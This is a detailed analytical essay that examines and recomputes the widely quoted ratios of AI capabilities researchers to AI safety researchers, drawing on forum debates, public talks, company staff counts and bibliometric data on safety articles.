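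Lizka repeated Guthmann's question when she featured the essay. She thought some work was in a grey area between alignment and capabilities, which made the amounts of each hard to compare, but she didn't accept that all capabilities work could be defended as relevant to safety. Nobody in the discussion offered a definition that would settle the friend's case.

Jonas Hallgren accepted Aschenbrenner's count of 300 safety researchers but objected to how he described them. Hallgren wrote that most of them weren't doing abstract theory, and that their work could look pointless to someone who hadn't engaged with it. For example, Aschenbrenner had dismissed Paul Christiano's work at the Alignment Research Center as too mathematical. Hallgren thought Christiano did learn from the real world, by working through stories about how an AI system could fail and looking for how each proposed solution would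 fail.

McAleese himself praised the essay in a comment and was surprised at how small OpenAI's team was, but he didn't mention his earlier doubts about the 100,000 figure.

#### Whether more people would help

Geoffrey Miller wrote the highest-scoring reply in the thread. He agreed with about 80% of the essay but not with its premise that alignment is solvable. He argued that people, companies and countries aren't aligned with each other, so there is no reason to expect an AI system to be aligned with all of them at once. He worried that the promise of a solution encouraged companies to go faster, and he wanted to slow or stop AI development.

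If Miller is right, a better ratio wouldn't make anyone much safer. Another commenter replied that Miller's standard was too high, because an AI system that followed the wishes of almost any ordinary person would still be acceptable. Aschenbrenner's aim was closer to that standard. He only wanted AI systems to reliably do what their operators tell them, and regarded conflicts between people as a separate problem that societies already deal with.

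Jan Kulveit made a different objection, first on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, and then under the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought Aschenbrenner was at least as confused about the difficulties as the researchers he criticised. He read the essay as treating alignment as a problem that could be solved by spending money and attracting better machine-learning researchers, which he didn't find promising. He also objected to Lizka's decision to feature the essay, because he thought it caricatured other people's work and that a newcomer with the same ideas would probably not have been featured.

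Evan Gaensbauer, who liked the essay, raised a practical problem with recruiting from the 100,000. Working on alignment with real AI systems, especially at companies, often advances capabilities too, and he thought that many alignment researchers avoided it for this reason. In that case, if a thousand people moved from capabilities to alignment, some of them would still be doing capabilities work, and the change in the ratio would overstate the shift in effort.

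#### The ratio as a call to join

Some readers found the numbers encouraging. One wrote on both forums that they still had hope because 100,000 against 300 meant that humanity hadn't yet tried to solve alignment. They urged people to publish ideas they had kept to themselves and to apply for funding.

This comment relies on the larger number in a way the usual argument about neglectedness doesn't. The commenter sympathized with the fear that new alignment researchers do more harm than good, presumably by helping to advance capabilities, but replied that one more capabilities researcher among 100,000 was "a drop in the bucket". One person does add only 0.001%, but the argument assumes that the newcomer would have about as much effect as an average member of the 100,000. Someone who came up with another method like RLHF would have a far larger effect.

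Another reader thought the comment was meant to inspire rather than to share a useful insight. Denise Melchin appreciated the numbers in the essay, but thought it didn't make clear what people should do if Aschenbrenner convinced them.

Aschenbrenner believed that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but couldn't find enough great ones. Other replies suggested that some people who wanted to do this work had trouble getting jobs or funding. A LessWrong reader had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team, which gave its small, fixed number of places to others. Someone else had left a technology job a year and a half earlier to work on alignment and reported that funding was hard to get. These are only two people, and both accounts are compatible with a lack of *great* researchers. But if there were more applicants than jobs, a ratio of 300 to 1 would partly reflect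 how many positions employers and funders were willing to pay for.

### What happened to the qualifications

Readers began repeating the figures without their qualifications almost immediately, directly below the essay itself:

| Who | Version of the figures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallgren | "Only 300 people working on alignment" | "Counting generously", the source, and the limit to full-time technical researchers |
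| The hopeful reader | 100,000 capabilities researchers against 300 alignment researchers | "Plausibly", the date and both sources |
| Miller | "100,000 or so AI researchers, devs, and entrepreneurs" | The source and the original definition |

These commenters repeated the two round numbers but mostly left out the year and the reasons for doubt. Only Miller kept any sign of uncertainty about the number he used. Their versions show which parts of a statistic people tend to remember. None of them did anything wrong, because the essay was on the same page and anyone could check it.

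Miller also counted software developers and entrepreneurs among the 100,000. Aschenbrenner's number was a guess about researchers, so adding these groups should have made it much larger. Miller also pointed out that the 8 billion people on Earth could stop the 100,000 who were building AI, whom they outnumber 80,000 to 1.

The missing date matters more as time passes. The count of 300 safety researchers is from September 2022 and the conference attendance is from 2021, so the ratio was already a little out of date when Aschenbrenner published it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of technical safety researchers at 600, twice the earlier count. Changing only that number would cut the ratio from 333:1 to 167:1, though the number of AI researchers has grown as well. Someone who quotes "300 to 1" as a current figure in 2026 is relying on a safety count from 2022.

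### "A few hundred people" in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner reached a much larger audience with *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the introduction, he wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood what was about to happen in AI, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs. This is a different group from the 300 in the earlier essay. It could easily include a capabilities researcher, and it might leave out an alignment researcher who expects slow progress.

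In the chapter on alignment, he softened the old title to "not enough people are on the ball". He still wanted much more ambitious efforts but thought better of the existing ones. In 2023 he had thought the labs' plan of improvising with help from weaker AI systems should be "Plan B or Plan E". A year later, after working on alignment at OpenAI, he set out what he called the default plan for muddling through and explained why he was optimistic about it.

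## Tristan Harris's "30 to 1" and Geoffrey Hinton's "99 to 1"

Unlike Aschenbrenner, who told his readers which two numbers he had divided, Harris and Hinton gave general audiences ratios without any counts. Harris spoke first, in a talk with Raskin that the Center for Humane Technology's web page *The AI Dilemma* dates to 9 March 2023 and lists as having 3.6 million views. Aschenbrenner published his essay 20 days after the talk, so Harris can't have taken the figure from him.

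### The remark in "The AI Dilemma"

Harris described how the talk came about in an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Making Sense*, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said that people he knew at AI labs phoned him in January 2023, worried that the race between the companies was out of control. He and Raskin then interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" and turned what they heard into a presentation. In its notes to the podcast version of the talk, the Center for Humane Technology says they showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

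Harris gives the ratio late in the talk, while raising and rejecting a series of reassurances about AI. One is that companies release AI slowly, but ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Another is that nobody would put it in front of children, but Snapchat had just added a chatbot to its app. When Raskin posed as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older, the chatbot suggested candles and music. Harris then says that "at least there's lots and lots and lots of safety researchers", and counters with the 30 to 1 gap.

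He spends one sentence on it, then disputes the idea that researchers at least have no profit motive. He says AI development moved from universities to a few big labs because only those labs could afford the computing power. By that argument, a better ratio wouldn't be very reassuring if the extra safety researchers all worked for the same companies.

Harris wanted companies to slow down the public release of large language models, not more safety researchers. He said the safety experts he had phoned thought a slowdown would help most. Aschenbrenner used his ratio to recruit people, while Harris only needed to show that safety researchers were scarce. A ratio of 10 to 1 or 300 to 1 would have shown that just as well, so he had little reason to check the number.

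The Singju Post's transcript of the talk contains no source for the ratio, but it includes only the spoken words, and Harris may have shown a source on a slide. The Center for Humane Technology's web page about the talk doesn't give one either. The podcast notes recommend a television interview with Harris and Raskin, a music video that Raskin made with AI, the 1983 film *The Day After*, and a televised discussion of nuclear weapons that followed it. None of these is likely to contain a count of AI researchers.

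### Where 30 to 1 could have come from

The interviews are probably the best guess for the source of the figure, since any of the hundred or so people interviewed could have mentioned it. Whoever did might have seen the ambiguous "30x" label in the 2022 *State of AI Report*.

Someone at a lab could also have been describing the ratio at the labs. Aschenbrenner's figures for three labs that month gave 26 to 41 employees for each person on alignment, and those in Olson's 2026 column give about 28 other employees for each safety worker. So 30 to 1 is believable for staff at the leading labs. But Harris said the gap existed "in the field", which sounds like everyone in AI. Lab staff also include many people who aren't building anything.

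Harris was more specific at a later event, the AI for Good Global Summit. According to Omoro's summary, *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, he described a 30 to 1 gap between people who publish papers on AI capabilities and people who publish on AI safety, though the wording may not be Harris's own. This is the only version of his ratio that somebody could have calculated from public records. It would mean that about 3% of authors worked on safety, which is close to the share of around 2% that some counts of AI papers have found.

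It fits badly with the headcounts, though. In 2020, 87,000 people published AI research on arXiv. One safety author for every 30 would be 2,900 people, nearly ten times the 300 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2022 count. Both numbers could be right if most of the 2,900 were academics whose papers touched on safety. For example, someone who wrote a single paper on how to fool an image-recognition system might count as a safety author, but McAleese would have had no reason to list her. If Harris's ratio did begin as a count of authors, it was based on a much broader definition of safety researcher than McAleese's.

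In another conversation, transcribed on SayIt as *Tristan Harris*, Harris gives a version of the ratio that doesn't mention papers. He says there are "30 times more people racing to increase the power" of AI, and wants to flip this to 30 times as much investment in safety, coordination and care. He switches from people to investment mid-sentence, so it's hard to tell which he wanted to flip. If he meant people, and there were 300 safety researchers, then 8,700 of the 9,000 capabilities researchers would have to switch to safety. If he meant money, far fewer people might need to switch, because a funder could spend much of it on computing power for existing safety researchers.

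### Hinton's 99 people

Hinton spoke at the Collision technology conference in Toronto on 28 June 2023, the day after *Nature* published an editorial that he criticised on stage. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* gives the fullest account of the exchange.

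Thompson had brought up Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and thinks AI will do more good than bad. Hinton answered that he wasn't convinced a good AI could stop a bad one from getting control. He wanted AI's developers to put a lot of work into understanding how it might try to take over, and to do so before it became smarter than people. He suggested governments could encourage the big companies to put "comparable resources" into this. He then gave the figure of 99 people against one, adding that "maybe you want to be more balanced".

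He almost certainly meant this as an illustration. The two numbers add up to 100, as you would expect if he wanted to say "one per cent" more vividly. He didn't say where the 100 people worked, and it would be difficult to count the "very smart" people on either side.

Hinton was also fairly new to the subject. In the *Making Sense* episode that The Singju Post transcribed, the host, Sam Harris, says that for years Hinton gave hardly any credence to worries about alignment, but changed his mind when AI began to progress much faster than anyone had expected. Hinton may not have known how many people were working on the problem worldwide.

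But Hinton had spent a decade at Google and must have had some idea of what his colleagues worked on. Given Hogarth's 2% for DeepMind and Aschenbrenner's "almost none" for Google Brain, it was reasonable for him to think that about one person in a hundred worked on safety.

Hinton's one very smart person is working on only the last of the six AI risks he had listed earlier in the talk: bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and threats to humanity's existence. A researcher who builds software to detect fake videos wouldn't count, because she is working on fake news and not on stopping AI from taking over.

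"Comparable resources" suggests that Hinton wanted something close to an equal split. If there were 300 safety researchers and 99 times as many capabilities researchers, 14,700 people would have to switch to safety to make the two groups equal. But he was talking about resources in general, and companies could also move closer to an equal split by giving safety researchers more computing power.

Web Summit, the conference organiser, covered another of Hinton's appearances in *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*. The headline demand is for compulsion, whereas at Collision Hinton had talked about encouragement. But "lots" of experiments doesn't specify a share of effort. A company could run hundreds of them with a small team, especially if AI systems did much of the work.

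### How the press reported Hinton's remark

Arab News quoted the remark without commenting on the number. Its story opened with Hinton urging governments to step in, but left out his suggestion that they encourage companies to spend comparable resources on safety. He made that suggestion just before mentioning the 99 people, and it explains why he mentioned them. InnovationLeader's *Six Areas of Concern from the Godfather of AI* put the quotation under the heading "Averting Doomsday", after his advice to run experiments on how AI tries to get control. The article ended the quotation before the words about balance.

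Web Summit, which ran the conference, printed the remark twice in its article, once as a separate display quotation. Someone skimming the page would see a precise-looking figure from a famous scientist, with nothing nearby to suggest he was speaking loosely. Still, all three outlets attributed the figure to Hinton, and none presented it as a research finding. Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023) instead took its headline from his answer about good and bad AI.

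The Arab News report also included Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist who disagreed with Hinton and thought it was premature to talk about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. She compared it to "talking about overpopulation on Mars", a line she took from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The 99 to 1 ratio sounds alarming only to someone who already thinks an AI takeover is a serious possibility, and anyone who agrees with Guo might see it as a sensible way to divide up very smart people.

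### How many capabilities researchers the two figures imply

Since neither Harris nor Hinton gave a safety count, the number of capabilities researchers that their ratios imply depends on which safety count one uses:

| Safety count | Whose count | Implied by 30 to 1 | Implied by 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Todd's 2022 thread | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 300 | McAleese's 2022 count of technical researchers | 9,000 | 29,700 |
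| 400 | 80,000 Hours, December 2022 | 12,000 | 39,600 |
| 1,000 | Harris's first thought in January 2023 | 30,000 | 99,000 |

With 300 safety researchers, both results are far below the 100,000 in Todd's thread and Aschenbrenner's essay.

The 9,000 is close to 80,000 Hours's 2026 estimate that fewer than 10,000 people do capabilities research on frontier AI, but the field was smaller when Harris spoke. By Aschenbrenner's figures, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 1,500 employees in March 2023. The other 7,500 people would have had to work at companies such as Google and Meta, at universities, or in China. That is possible if "building" AI includes work on more than the most advanced models.

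The 29,700 is nearer to Todd's revised estimate of 40,000. With the 80,000 Hours count of 400, Hinton's ratio gives 39,600, almost exactly Todd's number. The match isn't confirmation, because the table's eight results range from 3,000 to 99,000, and at least one was likely to be close to any capabilities count already published.

The last row comes from Harris's account on *Making Sense*. He recalled that when the lab employees phoned him, his first reaction was to ask whether 1,000 people hadn't already been working on AI safety and governance for a decade. If he still had that number in mind two months later, his 30 to 1 meant about 30,000 people on the other side. But he was recalling a passing thought from three years before, and "1,000 people" may just have been his way of saying "plenty". The number was also at the top of the range that 80,000 Hours gave at the time, which included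 people who had joined the field much more recently.

Harris's own answer to that question makes the ratio less important. He said that all the documents these people had produced on policy and governance weren't turning into action, and he thinks the companies' incentives are the real problem. If he is right, increasing the number of safety researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 would halve the ratio, but it might mostly produce more documents without leading to more action.

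### Harris's move from people to money

By the spring of 2026, Harris was quoting a much larger ratio, 2,000 to 1, between spending on AI's power and spending on its safety. The figure appears in summaries of his March podcast conversation with Nate Hagens, which Hagens published as The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), and of his April appearances on *Modern Wisdom* and *Making Sense*.

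| Where Harris gave the figure | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI Dilemma", March 2023 | 30 to 1 | People building AI and people working on safety |
| AI for Good Global Summit | 30 to 1 | People publishing papers on capabilities and on safety |
| Interview with DLD News | 1,000 to 1 | Money for more powerful AI, and money for making AI safe or defending society |
| Three podcasts, March and April 2026 | 2,000 to 1 | Money for more powerful AI and money for safety |

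DLD News' *AI Ethics* gives the figure of 1,000 to 1. The smaller side of this ratio is unusually broad, since money for "defending society" could pay for things that no safety researcher works on. It might include retraining programmes, because in the same interview Harris worries that AI will disrupt millions of jobs and asks for more spending on helping society adapt. Counting more kinds of spending on the smaller side should lower the ratio, which may explain part of the difference between 1,000 and 2,000, but Harris could also have come across a newer estimate.

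StationLM's *The Great Simplification with Nate Hagens*, a summary of the March podcast, traces the 2,000 to 1 ratio to Stuart Russell's analysis of the funding gap between AI capability and safety research. Shortform's broader wording covers all spending on making AI more powerful, not just research.

Others could easily turn a ratio like this into a ratio of people when they repeat it, particularly since Harris used to quote one. The summaries of the three podcasts correctly present it as a ratio of money. Shortform gives the amounts in dollars, the summary of the March podcast refers to a "funding gap", and StationLM's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), which covers *Making Sense*, refers to a "spending gap". The DLD figure is easier to misremember, because 1,000 to 1 is also the ratio of people that Todd's thread implied in 2022.

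If both of Harris's ratios were true at the same time, the average capabilities researcher would have about 67 times as much funding as the average safety researcher. This isn't absurd, given what the largest training runs cost.

Harris's spoken figures are often approximate. On *Modern Wisdom* he described a data centre that Meta was building as almost the size of Manhattan, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). A few minutes later the host, Chris Williamson, said that it would be four times the size of Central Park. That area is about a quarter of Manhattan, which still supports Harris's point that the project is enormous. His point about safety spending would also hold if the true ratio were 500 to 1, but anyone who wants to calculate with the ratio needs Russell's analysis rather than a figure from a podcast.

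### "100 to 1"

People could easily round Hinton's 99 to 1 up to 100 to 1, but others have used 100 to 1 to compare spending. In SAN's *AI safety and the potential apocalypse*, an interviewee named Landes expects about $500 billion of investment in AI in a single year and guesses that "maybe" $1 goes to safety for every $100 that goes to capabilities.

If $500 billion is spent on capabilities, a ratio of 100 to 1 would mean $5 billion for safety, and Russell's 2,000 to 1 would mean $250 million. McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 people working on AI safety allows a rough check of these amounts. The $250 million would be about $227,000 per person, which could plausibly cover a salary and some overheads. The $5 billion would be about $4.5 million per person, which makes sense only if safety researchers use a great deal of computing power or if the money pays for many people McAleese didn't count.

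Kasewa, another interviewee in the same SAN story, compares headcounts, setting 100,000 machine-learning engineers and researchers who are trying to build very powerful AI against a safety community in the "low tens of thousands". If that means 20,000, the ratio is 5 to 1. Todd had set the same 100,000 against 100 safety researchers. The safety field has grown since 2022, but nowhere near 200-fold, so most of the difference must come from who counts as part of it. Kasewa was counting "people thinking about AI safety", which could include students on an introductory course, engineers who read about the subject in the evenings, and some of the 100,000.

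## The ratio recomputed with matching definitions

The best-known ratios divide the number of people who do any AI research by the few hundred who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. A fair comparison needs equally broad definitions, so either the safety count has to include everyone who makes any AI system safer, or the capabilities count has to include only the people building the most advanced systems. Either change lowers the ratio a great deal.

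### The original calculation with its uncertainty

If there were exactly 100,000 capabilities researchers, McAleese's 2022 range of 99 to 558 technical safety researchers would give a ratio between about 180 to 1 and 1,010 to 1. With Todd's range of about 13,000 to 120,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio could be as low as 23 to 1 or as high as about 1,200 to 1. The extremes are unlikely, because both counts would have to be wrong by the maximum amount in opposite directions, but 100 to 1 and 600 to 1 are both quite possible.

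Updating only the safety count to McAleese's figure of 600 for 2025 gives a ratio of 167 to 1. This ratio is misleading because it includes three years of growth in safety research and none in the rest of AI.

*The state of global AI research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, reports that the number of AI articles published each year rose 121% between 2017 and 2022, or about 17% a year. If the number of researchers grew at that rate, the 100,000 became about 160,000 by 2025, and the ratio was about 270 to 1. At 26% a year, the 100,000 would have doubled, as the safety count did, and the ratio would still be 333 to 1.

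### Counting articles instead of people

ETO's safety articles and AI articles come from one database, so its data also allow both sides to be measured in the same way. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. There were therefore 49 other AI articles for each one on safety.

ETO defines safety broadly. It counts an article if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This covers alignment and the monitoring of AI systems, but also bias, explainability, and how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. If the crop-disease student wrote a second paper about why her model fails on photographs taken in the rain, it would probably count as a safety article, while a paper on a faster way to train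 models in general wouldn't. ETO also leaves out most work on privacy and public policy, as well as studies of safety research itself.

ETO trained a classifier to identify safety articles because the database had more than a million articles, too many to read. Staff at CSET, the Washington think tank that ETO belongs to, labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that used keywords and other clues to identify safety articles, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that staff had judged at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out to be about safety. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. The classifier may be more accurate than any single rule because it learned from many of them together, but it still makes mistakes.

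ETO's rounded totals are about 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles, which is 2.5% rather than 2% and makes the ratio 39 to 1. The difference is probably due to rounding. A share that rounds to 2% can be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the ratio between about 66 to 1 and 39 to 1.

The 2% is also a six-year average. Safety articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 while AI articles grew 121%, so safety's share must have nearly doubled. If both grew at a steady rate, ETO's totals imply a ratio of about 58 to 1 in 2017 and 31 to 1 in 2022. However, ETO gives publication year as an example of the clues its classifier's rules could use. If some rules treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the growth in safety articles would be overstated.

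A ratio of articles matches a ratio of people only if safety researchers publish as often as everyone else and in teams of about the same size. Assuming they do, 2% of 100,000 researchers is 2,000 people, nearly seven times McAleese's count for 2022. Most of the difference must come from how safety research is defined. ETO's prominent groups of safety articles included work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, while McAleese deliberately left out work on biased algorithms.

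Safety articles were also cited more often, averaging 33 citations compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety's share of citations would be about 4%, or 23 to 1. But citations measure how much other researchers used the work, and are only weak evidence of how many people did it.

#### American and Chinese articles

ETO's two 2024 posts give each country's share of the world's safety articles and its share of the world's AI articles. Together with the totals, these show how much of each country's own AI research was about safety:

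| Authors | Share of the world's safety articles | Share of the world's AI articles | Safety share of their own AI articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 40% | 18% | 5.6% | 17 to 1 |
| European | 19% | 17% | 2.8% | 35 to 1 |
| Chinese | 12% | 25% | 1.2% | 82 to 1 |

The last two columns are approximate because the inputs are rounded. The Chinese figures cover only articles with English titles or abstracts, and the data don't show whether safety is more or less common in articles that appeared only in Chinese.

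Semafor's report on the study, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), gives safety shares of 5% for American papers and 1% for Chinese ones, close to the figures in the table. But it dates the papers to 2017–2021, a year less than ETO's period, and gives a total of 172,621 American papers. ETO's published shares imply about 216,000 for the full six years. Semafor saw the study before publication and may have had a version of the data that stopped a year earlier.

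DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the share as "less than 2%" in its summary but as 2% in its headline and text. ETO's totals, if anything, suggest slightly more than 2%.

#### Later editions

ETO has updated the figures twice. For 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles and again puts their share at about 2%. It calls the definition "very broad" and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

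The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Both figures imply a total of about 56,000. The number of AI articles for the same period is harder to find, but ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical uses of AI at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which 2.8% were about safety. The ratio would then be about 35 to 1.

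Comparing countries across the editions is risky. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21%, although each edition's period overlaps heavily with the one before. The first edition implies about 12,000 American safety articles for 2017 to 2022, slightly more than the newest one lists for 2019 to 2024. But American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the later period should have had more. Between editions, ETO improved its records of where authors work, which probably explains much of the drop in the American share.

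### Staff and papers at the leading companies

A narrower definition of capabilities researcher excludes the crop-disease student. ETO's data don't help much with that narrower count, because AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites, and a database of scholarly articles may miss it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in the newest edition, though the car-parts maker Robert Bosch is eighth with 93.

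In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched arXiv and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They included a paper if one of the three companies had put it on its website or if its first author worked at one of them. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, some of which their original version had missed because of an error in their code.

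The largest group, with 31 papers, was about better ways to use human feedback in training, including RLHF. Another 19 papers were about working out what happens inside a neural network, 10 about making models more robust, and nine about testing for dangerous capabilities. None were about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. A stricter count that treated all work on human feedback as capabilities research would leave 49 papers.

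The 80 papers aren't enough to calculate a ratio, because Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other papers. Even with that number, the ratio would be hard to interpret. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models. Including those papers would raise the ratio, while leaving out the capabilities research that all three companies keep secret would lower it.

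Staff numbers avoid the problem of secrecy, but they depend on what counts as a safety job. Olson's March 2026 figure of 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of 11,000 employees, works out to about 28 other employees for each safety worker. McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical safety researchers at the first three companies, and Mentat puts xAI's safety staff at two or three, for a total of up to 88. That would leave 124 other employees for each safety researcher. The dates are a few months apart, but most of the gap between 28 and 124 must come from who counts as safety staff.

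The average also combines companies that differ widely. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. OpenAI had roughly 21 other employees for each person on safety, and would have 39 if it grew to its planned 8,000 staff without hiring anyone for safety.

None of these figures compares capabilities researchers with safety researchers. If, for illustration, half of the employees outside safety worked on capabilities, the ratio would be about 14 to 1. The best match for McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers is the 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 10,000 frontier capabilities researchers, because the 600 mostly work on risks from frontier systems. Those two estimates give a ratio below 17 to 1.

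That figure has weaknesses too. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it got to 10,000. And one of McAleese's readers inferred that the true number of technical safety researchers was 50 to 100% higher than his count. If so, there were 900 to 1,200 of them, and the ratio was at most 8 to 11 to 1.

### Counting only work on superintelligence

Some people would count far fewer safety researchers. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Its two authors work on AI safety, though not on alignment. After talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the field worked on this problem, they wrote the post to correct that impression.

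Their short list of exceptions consisted of the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered academics and independent researchers, and two question marks. They classed most other work as indirect, including tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessments, policy, and methods for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

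The post doesn't give a total. McAleese's 2025 list has four full-time equivalents at the Alignment Research Center and eight at three small groups that study the mathematics of goal-directed systems. If the people at Google DeepMind and the scattered researchers bring the total to 30, dividing 100,000 by that total gives a ratio of more than 3,300 to 1.

This calculation defines safety research more narrowly than capabilities research. If making today's chatbots behave well doesn't count as work on superintelligence, then making a crop-disease model more accurate shouldn't either. 80,000 Hours puts the number of frontier researchers at 10,000 at most, which makes the ratio at most 333 to 1. Aschenbrenner's essay gives the same ratio before rounding, but with about ten times as many people in both groups.

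Several readers thought the definition was too strict. One estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, including people who study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans can't easily check, how models generalise from their training, and what happens inside them. This reader expected many lessons from current systems to remain useful for more powerful ones, and thought it would be a stretch to say that incremental work isn't alignment. If "a few hundred" means 300, the ratio of frontier capabilities researchers to alignment researchers is at most 33 to 1.

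Another reader couldn't see why the post counted the Alignment Research Center's ambitious attempt to understand neural networks but not the work of people building on existing methods. To this reader, the post seemed to exclude researchers for any contact with current frontier models. A commenter made a similar objection about debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. The post counted some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, but the commenter pointed out that debate isn't expected to keep working for AI of unlimited ability either.

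Defenders of the strict definition replied that aligning a superintelligence is a very different problem, and that researchers who want results on current models will naturally choose methods that work because the models are still weak, such as having people check the answers. Another commenter accepted that theory has a poor record when nobody can test it, but thought that building a superintelligence to test alignment methods on it would kill everyone.

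Much of this disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will carry over to far more capable ones, and counting researchers can't settle that. One commenter suggested a middle position, that researchers may only need methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. On that view, more of the current work would count.

In an edit, the authors called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and accepted that much, perhaps all, of the field's other work also ultimately aims at aligned superintelligence. A count of people trying to reduce severe risks should therefore include those doing that work. The strict count includes only people working on a solution they expect to hold however capable AI becomes.

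### Research by AI agents

None of the headcounts include AI agents, which now do a lot of work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. That figure measures running time, not useful results. If safety and capabilities researchers use agents equally, the ratio of effort stays the same as the ratio of people. If only capabilities researchers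 used them, and a day of agent time was worth a day of human work, 28 to 1 in people would become about 115 to 1 in effort. The real ratio is probably somewhere in between, depending on how companies divide their computing power. Headcounts are therefore becoming a poor guide to how much safety research gets done.

### The ratios side by side

In the rows for articles and company staff, the larger count includes the safety side, which the ratio leaves out.

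| Definition | Larger count | Safety count | Year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers and technical safety researchers | 100,000 | 99–558 | 2022 | 180–1,010 to 1 |
| The same, updating only the safety count | 100,000 | 600 | 2022 and 2025 | 167 to 1 |
| The same, with 17% annual growth in AI researchers | About 160,000 | 600 | 2025 | About 270 to 1 |
| AI articles and safety articles, broadly defined | 1.2 million | 30,000 | 2017–2022 | 39–49 to 1 |
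| The same, from the newest data | About 2 million | About 56,000 | 2019–2024 | About 35 to 1 |
| All staff and safety staff at four leading companies | More than 11,000 | 373 | 2026 | About 28 to 1 |
| All staff at those companies and their technical safety researchers | More than 11,000 | 88 | 2025–2026 | About 124 to 1 |
| Frontier capabilities researchers and technical safety researchers | Fewer than 10,000 | 600 | 2025–2026 | Below 17 to 1 |
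| Frontier capabilities researchers and people doing direct alignment work | Fewer than 10,000 | "A few hundred", taken as 300 | 2026 | Below about 33 to 1 |
| Frontier capabilities researchers and people working directly on aligning superintelligence | Fewer than 10,000 | 30 (illustrative) | 2026 | Below about 333 to 1 |
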